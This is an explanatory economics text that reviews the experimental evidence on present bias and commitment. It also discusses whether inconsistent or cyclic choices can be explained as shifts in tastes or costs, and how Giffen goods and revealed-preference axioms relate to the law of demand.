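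Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists critical of behavioural economics, mistakenly say in their book *Escaping Paternalism* that Halevy found only 10% of participants to be time-inconsistent (Bryan Caplan quotes the passage on Econlib). That figure is the share of students who were time-invariant but not stationary, the 12 in the fourth row of the table. Their inconsistency has the form that the β and δ model predicts, and they make up about a fifth of the inconsistent students.

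The correct figures still give little support to that model. Only three of those 12 students moved towards the earlier payment. Of all 61 who were inconsistent, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a split that chance could easily produce. Eighteen of the 37 had taken every immediate payment in at least one of the $100 lists, which Halevy suggests may mean that they were short of cash.

Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email, so that participants could not influence one another. In the first, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between a payment of about £20 and one that was £1 larger but came a week later. In the first week, 47% took the smaller payment if it was available within a day, against 38% or 39% if it was further off. This was a mild version of the pattern usually found when people make all their choices on the same day. But when the researchers compared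 people's earliest answer about a payment with their answer once it was due, they found 44 changes towards the smaller sum and 42 towards the larger.

The second experiment offered 201 Americans a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks or a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and anyone who wanted the $20 could have it within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 and 20 switched to the $21.

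As with cycles, people who are nearly indifferent will make some changes in both directions, so the evidence for present bias is an excess of impatient changes over patient ones. Read and colleagues found no such excess. They estimated, with 95% probability, that 43% to 58% of changes among people like their participants would be impatient.

Earlier experiments had given very different results. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel (1983) offered patients in a substance-abuse programme some money on Friday or 25% more on Monday. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler (2009) offered similar choices to MBA students. In an experiment by Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), people chose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, then again just before eating.

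| Experiment | Choice | Impatient changes | Patient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Read and colleagues, first | Money | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |

Read and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains the first two results. Members of each group saw one another daily and could discuss the choice. The patients may have encouraged one another to have money for the weekend, while the MBA students may have encouraged one another to take the better return. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the two groups moved in opposite directions.

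### Food and work

The snack experiment suggests that money may be the wrong thing to use when studying present bias. A present-biased person is supposed to overweight what she enjoys or suffers now, but someone who receives $100 today doesn't have to spend it today. Food and work are harder to move from one day to another.

Someone who plans to have an apple and then takes chocolate may have changed her mind because the chocolate was in front of her, rather than because time had passed. Read and colleagues discuss George Loewenstein's theory that sights and smells trigger such desires, and use frying bacon as an example. Without the smell of bacon, a person might prefer fruit even if she could have either immediately. Once she smelled the bacon, she might choose it even if she had to wait longer for it. We can usually soon eat the food we smell, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the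 smell for an effect of time.

Experiments that use work instead of money avoid this difficulty. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people allocate work between dates, first in advance and again when some of it was imminent. They found considerably more present bias than in a companion experiment with money, where there was very little time inconsistency. This is the best evidence that people put things off merely because time has passed, since the work was the same on both occasions.

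Halevy was not convinced by an earlier version of the paper. Participants had made their advance choices in a laboratory and their later choices online, so the setting had changed as well as the date. He also objected that early and late choices had different odds of being randomly selected to count, and people are sensitive to such differences. A follow-up experiment removed the difference in odds. By Halevy's account, the gap between planned and later work was then statistically significant only when postponing a task added a lot of work.

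Reddinger (2025) tested whether present bias depends on how likely a choice is to take effect. Workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. If he is right, experiments that pay out on only a few randomly chosen decisions may miss much of the effect. This cannot fully explain the results for money, though, because in a group that Read and colleagues guaranteed their chosen gift certificate, six people became less patient and eight became more patient.

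The use of hypothetical rewards also doesn't seem to explain why experiments disagree. Cheung reports that his 2023 meta-analysis with Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang found no difference between estimates of present bias from hypothetical rewards and those from real ones.

### Paying to remove an option

Someone who knows that she is present-biased may pay to remove one of her options. On day 0, the woman who plans to wait for $120 would give up as much as $20 of it for an arrangement that stopped her from taking the $100 on day 30. A person whose choices vary at random has no reason to restrict them, and someone who expects her circumstances to change has a reason to keep her options open. A demand for commitment is therefore evidence of present bias that doesn't depend on interpreting pairs of answers.

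Strotz had his own university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He saw the same motive in Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid poor returns but kept the money out of reach. According to Ainslie (2015), even pigeons and rats can learn to use a device whose only effect is to prevent them from later switching to a smaller, earlier reward.

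The field evidence that Halevy collects is more mixed. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied savings accounts in the Philippines that restricted savers' access to their money. They found that 28% of people gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions, and that these answers correlated with opening such an account. In other studies, 35% of workers took up pay schemes with a built-in commitment, but only 11% of smokers took up a commitment account for quitting. The most direct link comes from Augenblick and colleagues, who found that present bias in how people allocated work predicted whether they wanted a binding commitment.

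If present bias is common, why don't more people bind themselves to their plans? Strotz's answer was that people value flexibility because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. People may also fail to foresee their own inconsistency. In an experiment on effort, Gibson and co-authors studied how people responded to information about their past choices. The responses showed that present bias could not be the only source of inconsistency, but they fitted optimism, which would also explain why few people want commitments.

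People may also keep their plans without outside help. Ainslie argues that someone can resist temptation by treating today's choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the woman with a β of 0.6 faces the choice between $100 and $120 in each of four months, and believes she will choose the same way every time. Taking the earlier sum is worth 100 today plus 60 for each of the other three months, or 280. Waiting is worth 72 for each of the four, or 288. So she waits, although she would have taken the $100 if she had considered today's choice alone. Someone who reasons this way could keep most of her plans without ever buying a commitment.

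### The sceptics and a reply

Rizzo and Whitman argue that economists have overstated time inconsistency. In the passages that Caplan quotes on Econlib, they stress that most people in the repeated experiments did not switch, and that those who did often became more patient. Apart from the 10% figure, this is a fair account of the experiments with money, but not of those with work or food, where choices shift more clearly towards the present.

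They also suggest that inconsistency may come from how people perceive time. A year is 300% longer than three months, but people rate it as feeling only 35% longer. This might explain present bias, but it does not remove the bias. If the 30th and 31st days from now feel almost equally distant, the day's wait between them will seem trivial in advance but longer when it arrives, and the person will abandon her plan for that reason.

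Caplan replies that the whole idea of time inconsistency is that people predictably change their minds, and asks what would be a sign of irrationality if this is not. He treats the distorted sense of time as further evidence. However, his reply does not address how often people change their minds or whether the changes are predictable. In choices about money, the changes mostly seem to be unpredictable. Even where they are predictable, Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in disagreeing with one's later self, provided that one takes the conflict into account when planning.

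Inconsistency may not make people worse off. Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment with 881 participants in which Nathan Berg and colleagues found that time-inconsistent people earned substantially more than consistent ones. The consistent people tended to be consistently impatient, so they kept taking the smaller, earlier payment.

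## Can every inconsistency be explained as a shift in demand?

An exam question on Econlib describes a supermarket that sold 200 oranges on Monday at $0.75 each and 400 on Friday at $1.00. Joe, an employee, concludes that the law of demand is wrong. The expected answer is that other things were not equal, because demand for oranges had risen, just as demand for strawberries rose when raspberries became expensive.

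Joe's figures alone don't show that demand rose. We would also need to know something else about Friday, such as whether the weather was hot or the shop had run out of apples. A reader's comment under the question compares the law with the conservation of energy, since apparent violations of conservation laws have led physicists to many discoveries. That is a good reason to look for a hidden shift, but we would still have to find evidence of one, as the physicists did.

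When someone makes inconsistent choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, economists often say that her tastes or costs changed between the choices, or that the options were not really the same each time.

### Changes of mind

Ludwig von Mises, a leading economist of the Austrian school, denied that a cycle of choices could show anyone to be irrational. In *Human Action* (1949), he argues that a person never performs two actions at the same time. So if she chooses a over b and then b over c, we may not combine the two choices into a single ranking, however short the interval between them. If she later chooses c over a, this only shows that her valuations can change. Mises also argues that a person's earlier plan is no better a standard for judging what she does today than any other idea, so his argument would excuse time inconsistency as well as cycles.

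Block and Barnett defend this view with the example of Green, an American planning a trip to Canada at a time when the two countries' dollars have equal value. He pays $5 to change US$100 into Canadian money, decides not to go, and pays another $5 to change it back. He ends up $10 poorer, but nobody would call him irrational. Block and Barnett point out that department stores accept returns because people change their minds like this.

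We believe this explanation because we know about the cancelled trip. Block and Barnett also apply it without such information. They say that the high rate of cycles among young children needs no special explanation, because people change their minds, often for reasons nobody can account for. But this doesn't explain why four-year-olds would change their minds so much more often than adults, and it would have fitted just as well if adults had produced most of the cycles.

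Hudík (2012), in *Transitivity*, replies that Block and Barnett are attacking the wrong assumption. We can observe people's choices but not their preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that we can tell from choices whether preferences are transitive if we assume that people choose what they prefer and that their preferences don't change. So when choices are inconsistent, either the preferences are intransitive or they have changed, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Most economists assume that preferences are stable, so they conclude from inconsistent choices that the preferences are intransitive. Block and Barnett want to refute transitivity, but they assume that preferences have changed, which means that no choice could ever count against it.

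Mises's argument has another gap, because a person can express three preferences in a single action. She could fill in a form that tells a broker which option to take from each of three pairs, read it through and hand it in. Handing in the form is one action, but the choices on it could still be cyclic. Mises accepts in a footnote that a plan can contradict itself.

Hudík also argues for assuming stable preferences. Economists have no theory of how tastes change, so saying that Green's tastes changed merely labels what they can't explain. Hudík would first look for something that made Green cancel, such as new information about the trip. This matters more for whole markets. If demand for trips to Canada falls sharply, thousands of people like Green are unlikely to have changed their minds independently. They probably had a common reason, which an economist can look for.

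### Changes in costs

Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the most extreme version of this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is a Latin saying that means there is no arguing about tastes. They reinterpret it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change from year to year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, an economist should therefore look for a change in prices or incomes, including implicit prices that aren't listed in shops.

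One of their examples is a person who likes good music more the more she hears of it. This looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that she has always wanted what they call music appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Suppose an hour of her time is worth $20. As a beginner she gets two units of appreciation from an hour of listening, so each unit costs her $10. With practice she gets four units an hour, and each costs $5. She consumes more appreciation because its cost has fallen. (Economists call such a cost a shadow price, because nobody actually charges it.)

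She will not necessarily spend more time listening. Suppose she used to get 10 units of appreciation a week from five hours of listening, and each unit now takes half as long. If that leads her to want 16 units, she needs only four hours, but if she wants 30, she needs seven and a half. Her listening therefore grows only if her demand for appreciation responds strongly to its shadow price. Stigler and Becker argue that past heroin use instead makes euphoria harder to produce, which raises its shadow price. The user settles for less euphoria, but he takes more heroin than before if his demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its shadow price. They predict that a tax will do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmful good, but will have a larger effect on habits like music.

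This is a better explanation than an unexplained change of mind, because it has implications beyond the behaviour it was meant to explain. But listening skill is hard to measure, and an economist who may assume whatever amount fits the facts has as much freedom as one who may assume any change of taste. Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove directly that tastes are stable, and ask readers to judge the assumption by how useful its explanations are. Callahan (2001) objects that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. It is hard to see what change in price or skill would explain the switch better.

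The approach suits habits that build up over years. It is less useful for the cycles in Tversky's experiment, where prices, incomes and skills hardly changed between one pair of gambles and the next.

### Were the options the same?

The buyers who refused a car wax at $0.69 and bought it at $1.69 thought they were being offered a better wax. Another reader of the Econlib question makes a similar point about luxuries people buy to show they are rich. A lower price removes the signal, so the cheaper version is not really the same good.

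In 1991 the philosopher John Broome discussed how this applies to cycles, using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. This looks like a cycle of three options. However, if staying at home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome, Maurice has four options, which he ranks as follows:

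1. staying at home after refusing Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after refusing a climb.

There is no cycle in this list. But we can remove any cycle from anyone's preferences in the same way, because "A when the alternative was B" always differs in some way from "A when the alternative was C". Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can reasonably care whether he has been a coward, but not whether Rome was on the left or the right of the page.

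With this limit, transitivity again rules out some preferences. But an economist applying it must judge what it is reasonable to care about, and can't learn that from choices alone. Choices can still help a little. If Maurice really minds being a coward, he should be relieved to hear that bad weather has made the climb impossible, since he can then stay at home without shame.

Redescribing the outcome does not always work, even when the person's reasons are clear. *Rationality as a Process* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2018) discusses a case that the philosopher Frederic Schick took from George Orwell. Orwell had gone to Spain to fight fascists, but he did not shoot one who was running with his trousers falling down, because he saw him as a fellow human being. "A fascist" and "a fellow human being" describe the same man, so shooting him is the same outcome under both descriptions. Orwell's view of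 it changed. Rizzo and Whitman say that a person who shoots one day and holds fire the next, for this reason, is inconstant but not inconsistent. Orwell's case is therefore closer to Green's than to Maurice's.

### Uncertain wants and present bias

People usually know what they need today better than what they will need in six months. According to *Behavioral Theories II*, a chapter on time and uncertainty in economics, Fernandez-Villaverde and Mukherji (2003) pointed out that this can make people look present-biased when they are not.

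Suppose that people have a one in four chance of being short of cash in any given month. A dollar is worth 1.5 units of utility to them when they are short and 1 when they aren't. They don't discount the future, so a dollar in a later month is worth 1.125 on average. They choose between $175 and $192 four weeks later, the sums in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment.

| When the $175 is available | Value of $175 | Value of $192 | Choice |
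|---|---|---|---|
| In 26 weeks | 196.9 | 216 | $192 |
| Now, if short of cash | 262.5 | 216 | $175 |
| Now, if not short of cash | 175 | 216 | $192 |

Nobody plans to take the $175 in week 26, but a quarter of these people will take it when the week arrives. They will all have changed in the impatient direction, but they are not time-inconsistent, because they have learned that they need the money. So even a clear excess of impatient changes over patient ones could come from shifts in what people need.

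However, this explanation can't account for the demand for commitment. If these people can decide in week 26, their prospects are worth 1/4 × 262.5 + 3/4 × 216, or about 227.6. If they bind themselves now to take the $192, that falls to 216, so they would pay to keep the choice open. *Behavioral Theories II* makes this argument, and suggests that people buy health-club memberships partly to commit themselves to exercise. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that long-term members paid an average of $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. This is weaker evidence than demand for savings accounts that lock people's money away, because people might also buy a membership if they overestimated how often they would go.

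Uncertain wants don't explain another of Keren and Roelofsma's results either. When the payments were certain, 82% of people took the immediate $175. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% did, close to the 33% who took the smaller payment when both were uncertain and months away. The chapter uses this result against the β and δ model of present bias, which predicts no such drop. But halving the chance of both payments also halves both values, so people who maximise expected utility would make the same choice even if their wants were uncertain. People seem to attach special importance to certainty, as they do in Allais's puzzle.

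Against the charge of time inconsistency, Rizzo and Whitman argue more generally that actions at different times can't contradict one another the way statements can. A smoker who plans to quit and then doesn't may still be making up his mind. He has to weigh his doctor's warning, the pleasure of smoking, his family's medical history and the chance of better treatments. Economists find an inconsistency because they describe both the plan and the smoking with a single utility function that has present bias built into it.

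They are right that the smoker has not contradicted himself, but time inconsistency doesn't require a logical contradiction. If he resolves every evening to quit and smokes every morning, for months, it becomes hard to believe that he is still thinking it over.

### How to tell a shift from a cycle

If tastes can change without limit between choices, utility theory is compatible with anything people do. We can give a person a new utility function for each choice, with a value of 1 for whatever she chooses and 0 for everything else. She will then maximise utility however she behaves.

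A theory with fixed tastes can be wrong. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and pears.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost of the other week's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's fruit and had $2 left for more. If she always likes having more fruit, no single utility function fits both purchases. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the general condition, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper bought each bundle in a series when she could have afforded the next, she must not have bought the last bundle when the first would have cost less. A record of prices and purchases fits a single well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies this condition.

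The shopper may still have had a good reason to change, such as a recipe for pears in the first week. We should believe this if we have evidence of it apart from the purchases we are trying to explain. For example, she might have the recipe, or have bought pastry that week. In Joe's supermarket, we could check the weather and see whether sales of cold drinks rose with sales of oranges.

In an experiment, it helps to randomise the order of the questions. People may get tired, learn about the options as they go, or want a change from whatever they chose last. If any of these causes the cycles, the cycles should change or disappear when the same pairs come in a different order. But randomising does not rule out tastes that change for outside reasons, like those of Jim's adviser, who preferred whichever meeting place was nearest to her that day.

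Asking the same questions many times under the same conditions is more informative. Suppose someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, in whatever order we ask. If her tastes changed independently of our questions, her choices would satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1. Her choices give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Saying that her tastes change whenever we ask about a different pair, always in the direction that produces a cycle, would not be a different explanation, because a preference that depends on the pair in this way is what most people mean by a cyclic preference.

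Finally, anyone who explains an inconsistency as a shift in demand should be able to predict something from that shift. If hot weather explains the sales of oranges, sales should rise again on the next hot day. Rizzo and Whitman's view can also be tested. They follow Philip Wicksteed, who argued in 1910 that people correct their inconsistencies when these cause them enough trouble. Wicksteed's example is someone who lies awake half the night because he is cold, although he could easily reach a blanket. At each moment he would rather put up with the cold a little longer than move, but if the room gets cold enough he will reach for the blanket.

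Rizzo and Whitman also cite field research in which people who were randomly assigned trading experience violated the generalised axiom less often. If the violations were only changes of taste, it is not obvious why experience would reduce them. It seems more likely that these people had been making mistakes, or had not yet worked out what they wanted.

### Fred's lunch

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes a case that is hard to explain as a shift of any kind. Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, and since the extra $2 hardly matters to him, he heads for the spaghetti. Then he thinks of saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes it much more than spaghetti, and it too costs only $2 more. But when he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza, the difference is $4, which does matter to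 him, so he goes back to his original plan.

Baumann illustrates Fred's comparisons with these numbers.

| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Two steps of 0.3 in taste add up to 0.6, but differences in price don't add up in the same way. A single difference of $4 counts for a lot, even though two separate differences of $2 count for almost nothing.

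Baumann stipulates that Fred's tastes stay the same while he is deciding, and adds that we might have independent evidence of this. Anyone who claims that his tastes changed needs evidence too. They can't just argue that Fred would otherwise be irrational, since whether cyclic preferences are irrational is the question at issue. Fred's costs haven't changed either, since the prices stay the same and he hasn't yet bought or eaten anything.

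That leaves the possibility that his options were not the same each time. We could say that "spaghetti when compared with pizza" is a different option from "spaghetti when compared with saltimbocca". Or we could say that Fred compares differences, so that he prefers having spaghetti instead of pizza to paying $2 instead of $4. Both descriptions remove the cycle, but Baumann points out that they would also remove any meaningful transitivity from someone whose preferences were orderly. If Fred had preferred saltimbocca to pizza, the same descriptions would have split his three options into six, with nothing to connect one preference to the next, so transitivity would have held only because there was nothing for it to apply to.

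The redescription has a better chance under Broome's limit. Perhaps saltimbocca seems extravagant to Fred when he could have had a $2 pizza, but not when the alternative was spaghetti. If so, he should be happier to eat the same saltimbocca at the same price once he hears that the pizza place is closed. But in Baumann's story Fred cares only about taste and money, so nothing suggests that he would be.

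Fred shows that a cycle need not involve a shift, although he is imaginary and so doesn't show that anyone really has cyclic preferences. His reasoning is close to that of Tversky's car buyer, who accepts one cheap extra after another. Baumann's other example, Kurt, is much harder to understand. Kurt cares only about how fruit tastes, yet prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. If we met someone like Kurt, we would naturally suspect a change of mind, because he lacks the second consideration that explains Fred's cycle.

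### Giffen goods as a change of preference

Some writers also use shifts in demand to explain Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. The usual candidates are cheap staples that poor people depend on. An article on Mises Wire argues that these goods still obey the law of demand, because rising prices lower poor people's real incomes and shift their demand curves for the staple, so they buy more of it. In 2024, Reeves similarly treated Giffen goods as a change in preferences.

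The standard explanation of Giffen goods doesn't require preferences to change. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, they arise when people buy more of a good as they become poorer, and this effect of a price rise outweighs the incentive to switch to something else. Someone with fixed tastes can meet both conditions. Demand doesn't shift either, if a shift must come from something other than the good's own price, because that price is what makes the buyers poorer. As LibreTexts' *Giffen Goods* explains, economists derive a demand curve by changing the price, holding everything else fixed and working out what the consumer would buy. A curve derived this way can slope upwards. A Giffen good therefore doesn't require a shift in demand, though one may also occur if wages fall at the same time.

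Cycles may not threaten the law of demand, which economists who explain cycles as shifts may hope to protect. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) proves a form of the law for buyers who choose partly at random, whether or not their preferences are transitive.

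## Does the law of demand depend on utility maximisation?

Gary Becker claimed in 1962 that the law of demand hardly depends on preferences. He imagined a shopper who spends her whole budget but chooses what to buy at random. On average, she still buys less of a good when its price rises.

### A buyer who chooses at random

Suppose this shopper has $100 to divide between rice, at $1 a kilo, and everything else. Every division is equally likely, so on average she spends half her money on rice and buys 50 kilos. In general, if her income is m and the price is p, she buys an average of

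m/(2p).

If the price of rice rises to $2, her average falls to 25 kilos.

She may be buying less simply because $100 no longer goes as far. Her old average purchase, 50 kilos of rice and $50 of other things, would now cost $150. Suppose we compensate her by raising her income to $150, so that she can still just afford it. She now buys 150/4, or 37.5 kilos, still less than 50. This is an example of the compensated law of demand, according to which people buy less of a good when its price rises and their incomes rise just enough for them to afford what they bought before.

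This happens because her options have changed. With $100 and rice at $1, she could buy up to 100 kilos. With $150 and rice at $2, she can buy no more than 75, but she can buy more of other things. A random choice from the new options therefore contains less rice on average.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the divisions need not be equally likely. If the shopper spends an average share s of her income on rice, she buys an average of sm/p. A utility maximiser with Cobb-Douglas preferences spends a fixed share of her income on each good, so if her share for rice is also s, she buys the same amount. We therefore can't tell the two shoppers apart from their average purchases alone.

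Peck's proof assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. Shoppers who take a high price as a sign of quality, like the buyers of the car wax, might spend 20% of their $100 on a good at $1 and 60% at $2. They would then buy 20 units at the lower price and 30 at the higher one. So irrational buyers can violate the law of demand, though not at every price, since $100 buys at most 25 units at $4. Becker's claim was more modest. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes a passage in which he attributes downward-sloping demand curves to "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well".

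The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker the same year. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts his objection that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because he assumed that buyers accept the going price. Somebody has to set that price, and if every buyer and seller acted at random, nobody would notice unsold rice and mark it down. This is a good objection to a theory of how markets reach their prices, but it doesn't affect Becker's result about how buyers respond to the prices they face.

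In an article on Econlib, Marcus Shera points out another limit of Becker's argument. Becker's shopper responds to a price only because it removes some of her options, and many penalties don't remove any. Shera imagines a pedestrian who can hand over his wallet to a mugger or keep walking. The mugger will shoot him if he keeps walking, but he can still do it. A pedestrian who chose at random would keep walking just as often as if there were no mugger. Economists often apply the law of demand to penalties like this, such as fines and prison sentences, but Becker's argument doesn't support doing so.

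### A utility maximiser who buys more when the price rises

Maximising utility doesn't guarantee the law of demand either. Suppose a man needs 15,000 calories a week and, once he has them, wants as much meat as he can get. A loaf of bread provides 1,500 calories, and a $5 portion of meat provides 750.

| Price of a loaf | His income | Loaves | Portions of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $28 | 8 | 4 |
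| $2 | $28 | 9 | 2 |
| $2 | $36 | 8 | 4 |

When bread goes up to $2, his old diet would cost $36, which he doesn't have. If he kept the meat and cut back on bread, he would go hungry. Bread is still his cheapest source of calories, so he gives up two portions of meat and buys another loaf, which makes bread a Giffen good for him.

The last row shows what he would buy if we compensated him for the price rise. He would return to his old diet, so the substitution effect, which is the change in purchases after a compensated price rise, is zero. The rest of the change is the income effect, which comes from being poorer and here adds a loaf. For a utility maximiser, the substitution effect never increases purchases of the good whose price has risen. The income effect usually reduces them too, but with a Giffen good it increases them by more than the substitution effect reduces them.

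Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, write this as

e = h − bw.

In the equation e = h − bw, e is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%, and h is the change if the buyer is also compensated for the rise. The share of the budget spent on the good is b, and w is the percentage change in purchases when income rises by 1%. Suppose h is −0.2 and w is −0.8, so people buy less as they get richer. If the good takes up half the budget, e is −0.2 + 0.4, or +0.2, and people buy more when the price rises. If it takes up only 2%, e is about −0.18. A staple food can therefore be a Giffen good, but salt is very unlikely to be one.

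For a long time, nobody had a convincing real-world example of people buying more of a good because its price had risen. Textbooks cited potatoes in the Irish famine, but their price rose because blight had destroyed much of the crop, so the Irish as a whole could hardly have eaten more of them. Laboratory researchers had found the effect in rats choosing between root beer and quinine solution, and in smokers with a limited number of puffs. Stigler joked in 1987 that any economist who found a real exception to the law of demand would be sure of professional immortality.

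Jensen and Miller looked for a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises, among poor urban households in two Chinese provinces, Hunan and Gansu. They surveyed 650 households in each province, and in 2006 they gave randomly chosen households vouchers for five months, for rice in Hunan and for wheat flour in Gansu. The vouchers took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off the price of 500 grams, which for rice was normally about 1.20 yuan. Household members listed everything they had eaten the previous day, once before, once during and once after the voucher period. Because Jensen and Miller chose the voucher recipients at random, a hidden shift in demand can't easily explain the results. Hot weather or a change in wages, for example, would have affected households with and without vouchers alike.

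In Hunan, people got 64% of their calories from rice on average. When its price rose by 1%, they ate 0.22% more of it, though a result this large could easily be due to chance. But Jensen and Miller did not expect every poor household to eat more rice when its price rose. People who eat almost nothing but rice have no meat to give up, so they must eat less rice when it becomes more expensive. Among households that got less than 80% of their calories from rice, a 1% price rise increased rice consumption by 0.45%, a result significant at the 1% level. Households that got more than 80% of their calories from rice ate less of it when the price rose.

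The 80% line came from a calculation of the cheapest adequate diet. Any line between 70% and 90% still gave a significant increase, of between 0.27% and 0.47%, for the households below it. The change in meat consumption also fits the theory. In households that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person a day, a 1% rise in the price of rice reduced meat consumption by 1.13%.

The evidence from Gansu is weaker. Jensen and Miller found a sizeable increase among households that got between 40% and 60% of their calories from wheat flour, but they chose that range after looking at the data, and the increase was significant only at the 10% level. People in Gansu ate very little meat, which may explain the difference. Even in Hunan, the market as a whole might obey the law of demand, since richer households and the very poorest buy less rice when its price rises.

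Utility maximisers can also break a broader version of the law, even when there are no Giffen goods. This version says that when several prices change and income stays the same, multiplying each good's price change by the change in the quantity bought and adding up the results gives a negative total. Suppose someone with $100 first buys the 10 kilos of rice they need, then splits the remaining money equally between more rice and cloth.

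| Price of rice | Price of cloth | Kilos of rice | Yards of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | $5.00 | 10.56 | 1.00 |
| $9.50 | $4.00 | 10.26 | 0.625 |

The total is 0.50 × (−0.29) + (−1) × (−0.375), or about +0.23. If only one of the prices had changed, he would have obeyed the ordinary law. Kannai and Selden prove in *Violation of the Law of Demand* that several common kinds of utility function, including ones with minimum needs like his, break the broader law for some price changes. The broader law always holds for people whose budget shares don't depend on their income. Becker's random buyer spends constant shares on average, so her average purchases obey the broader law more reliably than those of many utility maximisers.

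### Deriving the compensated law

The compensated law follows from utility maximisation, but also from a much weaker assumption. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building demand theory on purchases alone. If someone buys x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. Samuelson's main condition, now called the weak axiom, is that she then never buys y when she can afford x. The shopper who bought 2 apples and 4 pears one week and 4 apples and 2 pears the next broke the weak axiom, because she could have afforded either bundle in both weeks.

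Suppose a shopper buys the bundle x at prices p. Write p·x for its cost, which is each price times the quantity bought, added up. Prices then change to p′, we compensate her so that she can still just afford x, and she buys a different bundle x′. If she spends all her money both times, the new bundle costs the same as the old one at the new prices:

p′·x′ = p′·x.

She could therefore have bought x again. By the weak axiom, she must have been unable to afford x′ when she bought x:

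p·x′ > p·x.

Subtracting what these say about the change in her purchases gives

(p′ − p)·(x′ − x) < 0.

If only the price of rice has changed, every other term in this sum is zero. The change in the price of rice multiplied by the change in the amount she buys is therefore negative, so she buys less if the price rises.

To get the ordinary law of demand, we take the compensation away again, which makes her poorer. If being poorer doesn't lead her to buy more rice, she still buys less than she did originally. The man who ate more bread satisfies the weak axiom but not this extra condition. So the ordinary law needs an assumption about how people respond to being poorer, which concerns their tastes rather than their consistency.

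This derivation doesn't require transitivity, and a shopper can satisfy the weak axiom even when her choices form a cycle. Suppose a shopper has $8 a week to spend on apples, pears and plums. Bundle A is 1 apple, 2 pears and 2 plums. Bundle B is 2 apples, 1 pear and 2 plums. Bundle C is 2 apples, 2 pears and 1 plum.

| Week | Price of an apple, a pear and a plum | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
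|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $1, $2 | $8 | $9 | $8 | A |
| 2 | $2, $2, $1 | $8 | $8 | $9 | B |
| 3 | $1, $2, $2 | $9 | $8 | $8 | C |

In week 1 she buys A when she could have had C. In week 2 she buys B when she could have had A, and in week 3 she buys C when she could have had B. So A is revealed preferred to C, C to B, and B to A. She never breaks the weak axiom, because when she buys a bundle, she can't afford the one she chose over it in another week. For example, she chooses A over C in week 1, but when she buys C in week 3, A costs $9, which is more than she can spend.

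She also obeys the compensated law throughout. The bundle she bought in one week still costs exactly $8 the next, so her income compensates her for the change in prices. Between weeks 1 and 2, pears rise in price by $1 and plums fall by $1, and she buys one fewer pear. Between weeks 2 and 3, plums rise, and she buys one fewer plum. If prices then return to those of week 1, apples rise, and she buys one fewer apple.

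This example needs three goods because, with only two, the weak axiom already rules out cycles. *Rationality in Economics* notes that Samuelson overlooked some difficulties with three or more goods, and that Hendrik Houthakker helped resolve them in 1950.

### What transitivity adds

Houthakker's solution was the strong axiom, which extends the weak one to chains of purchases and rules out the fruit buyer's choices. If A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and so on down to some other bundle Z, a shopper who satisfies the axiom never buys Z when she could have afforded A.

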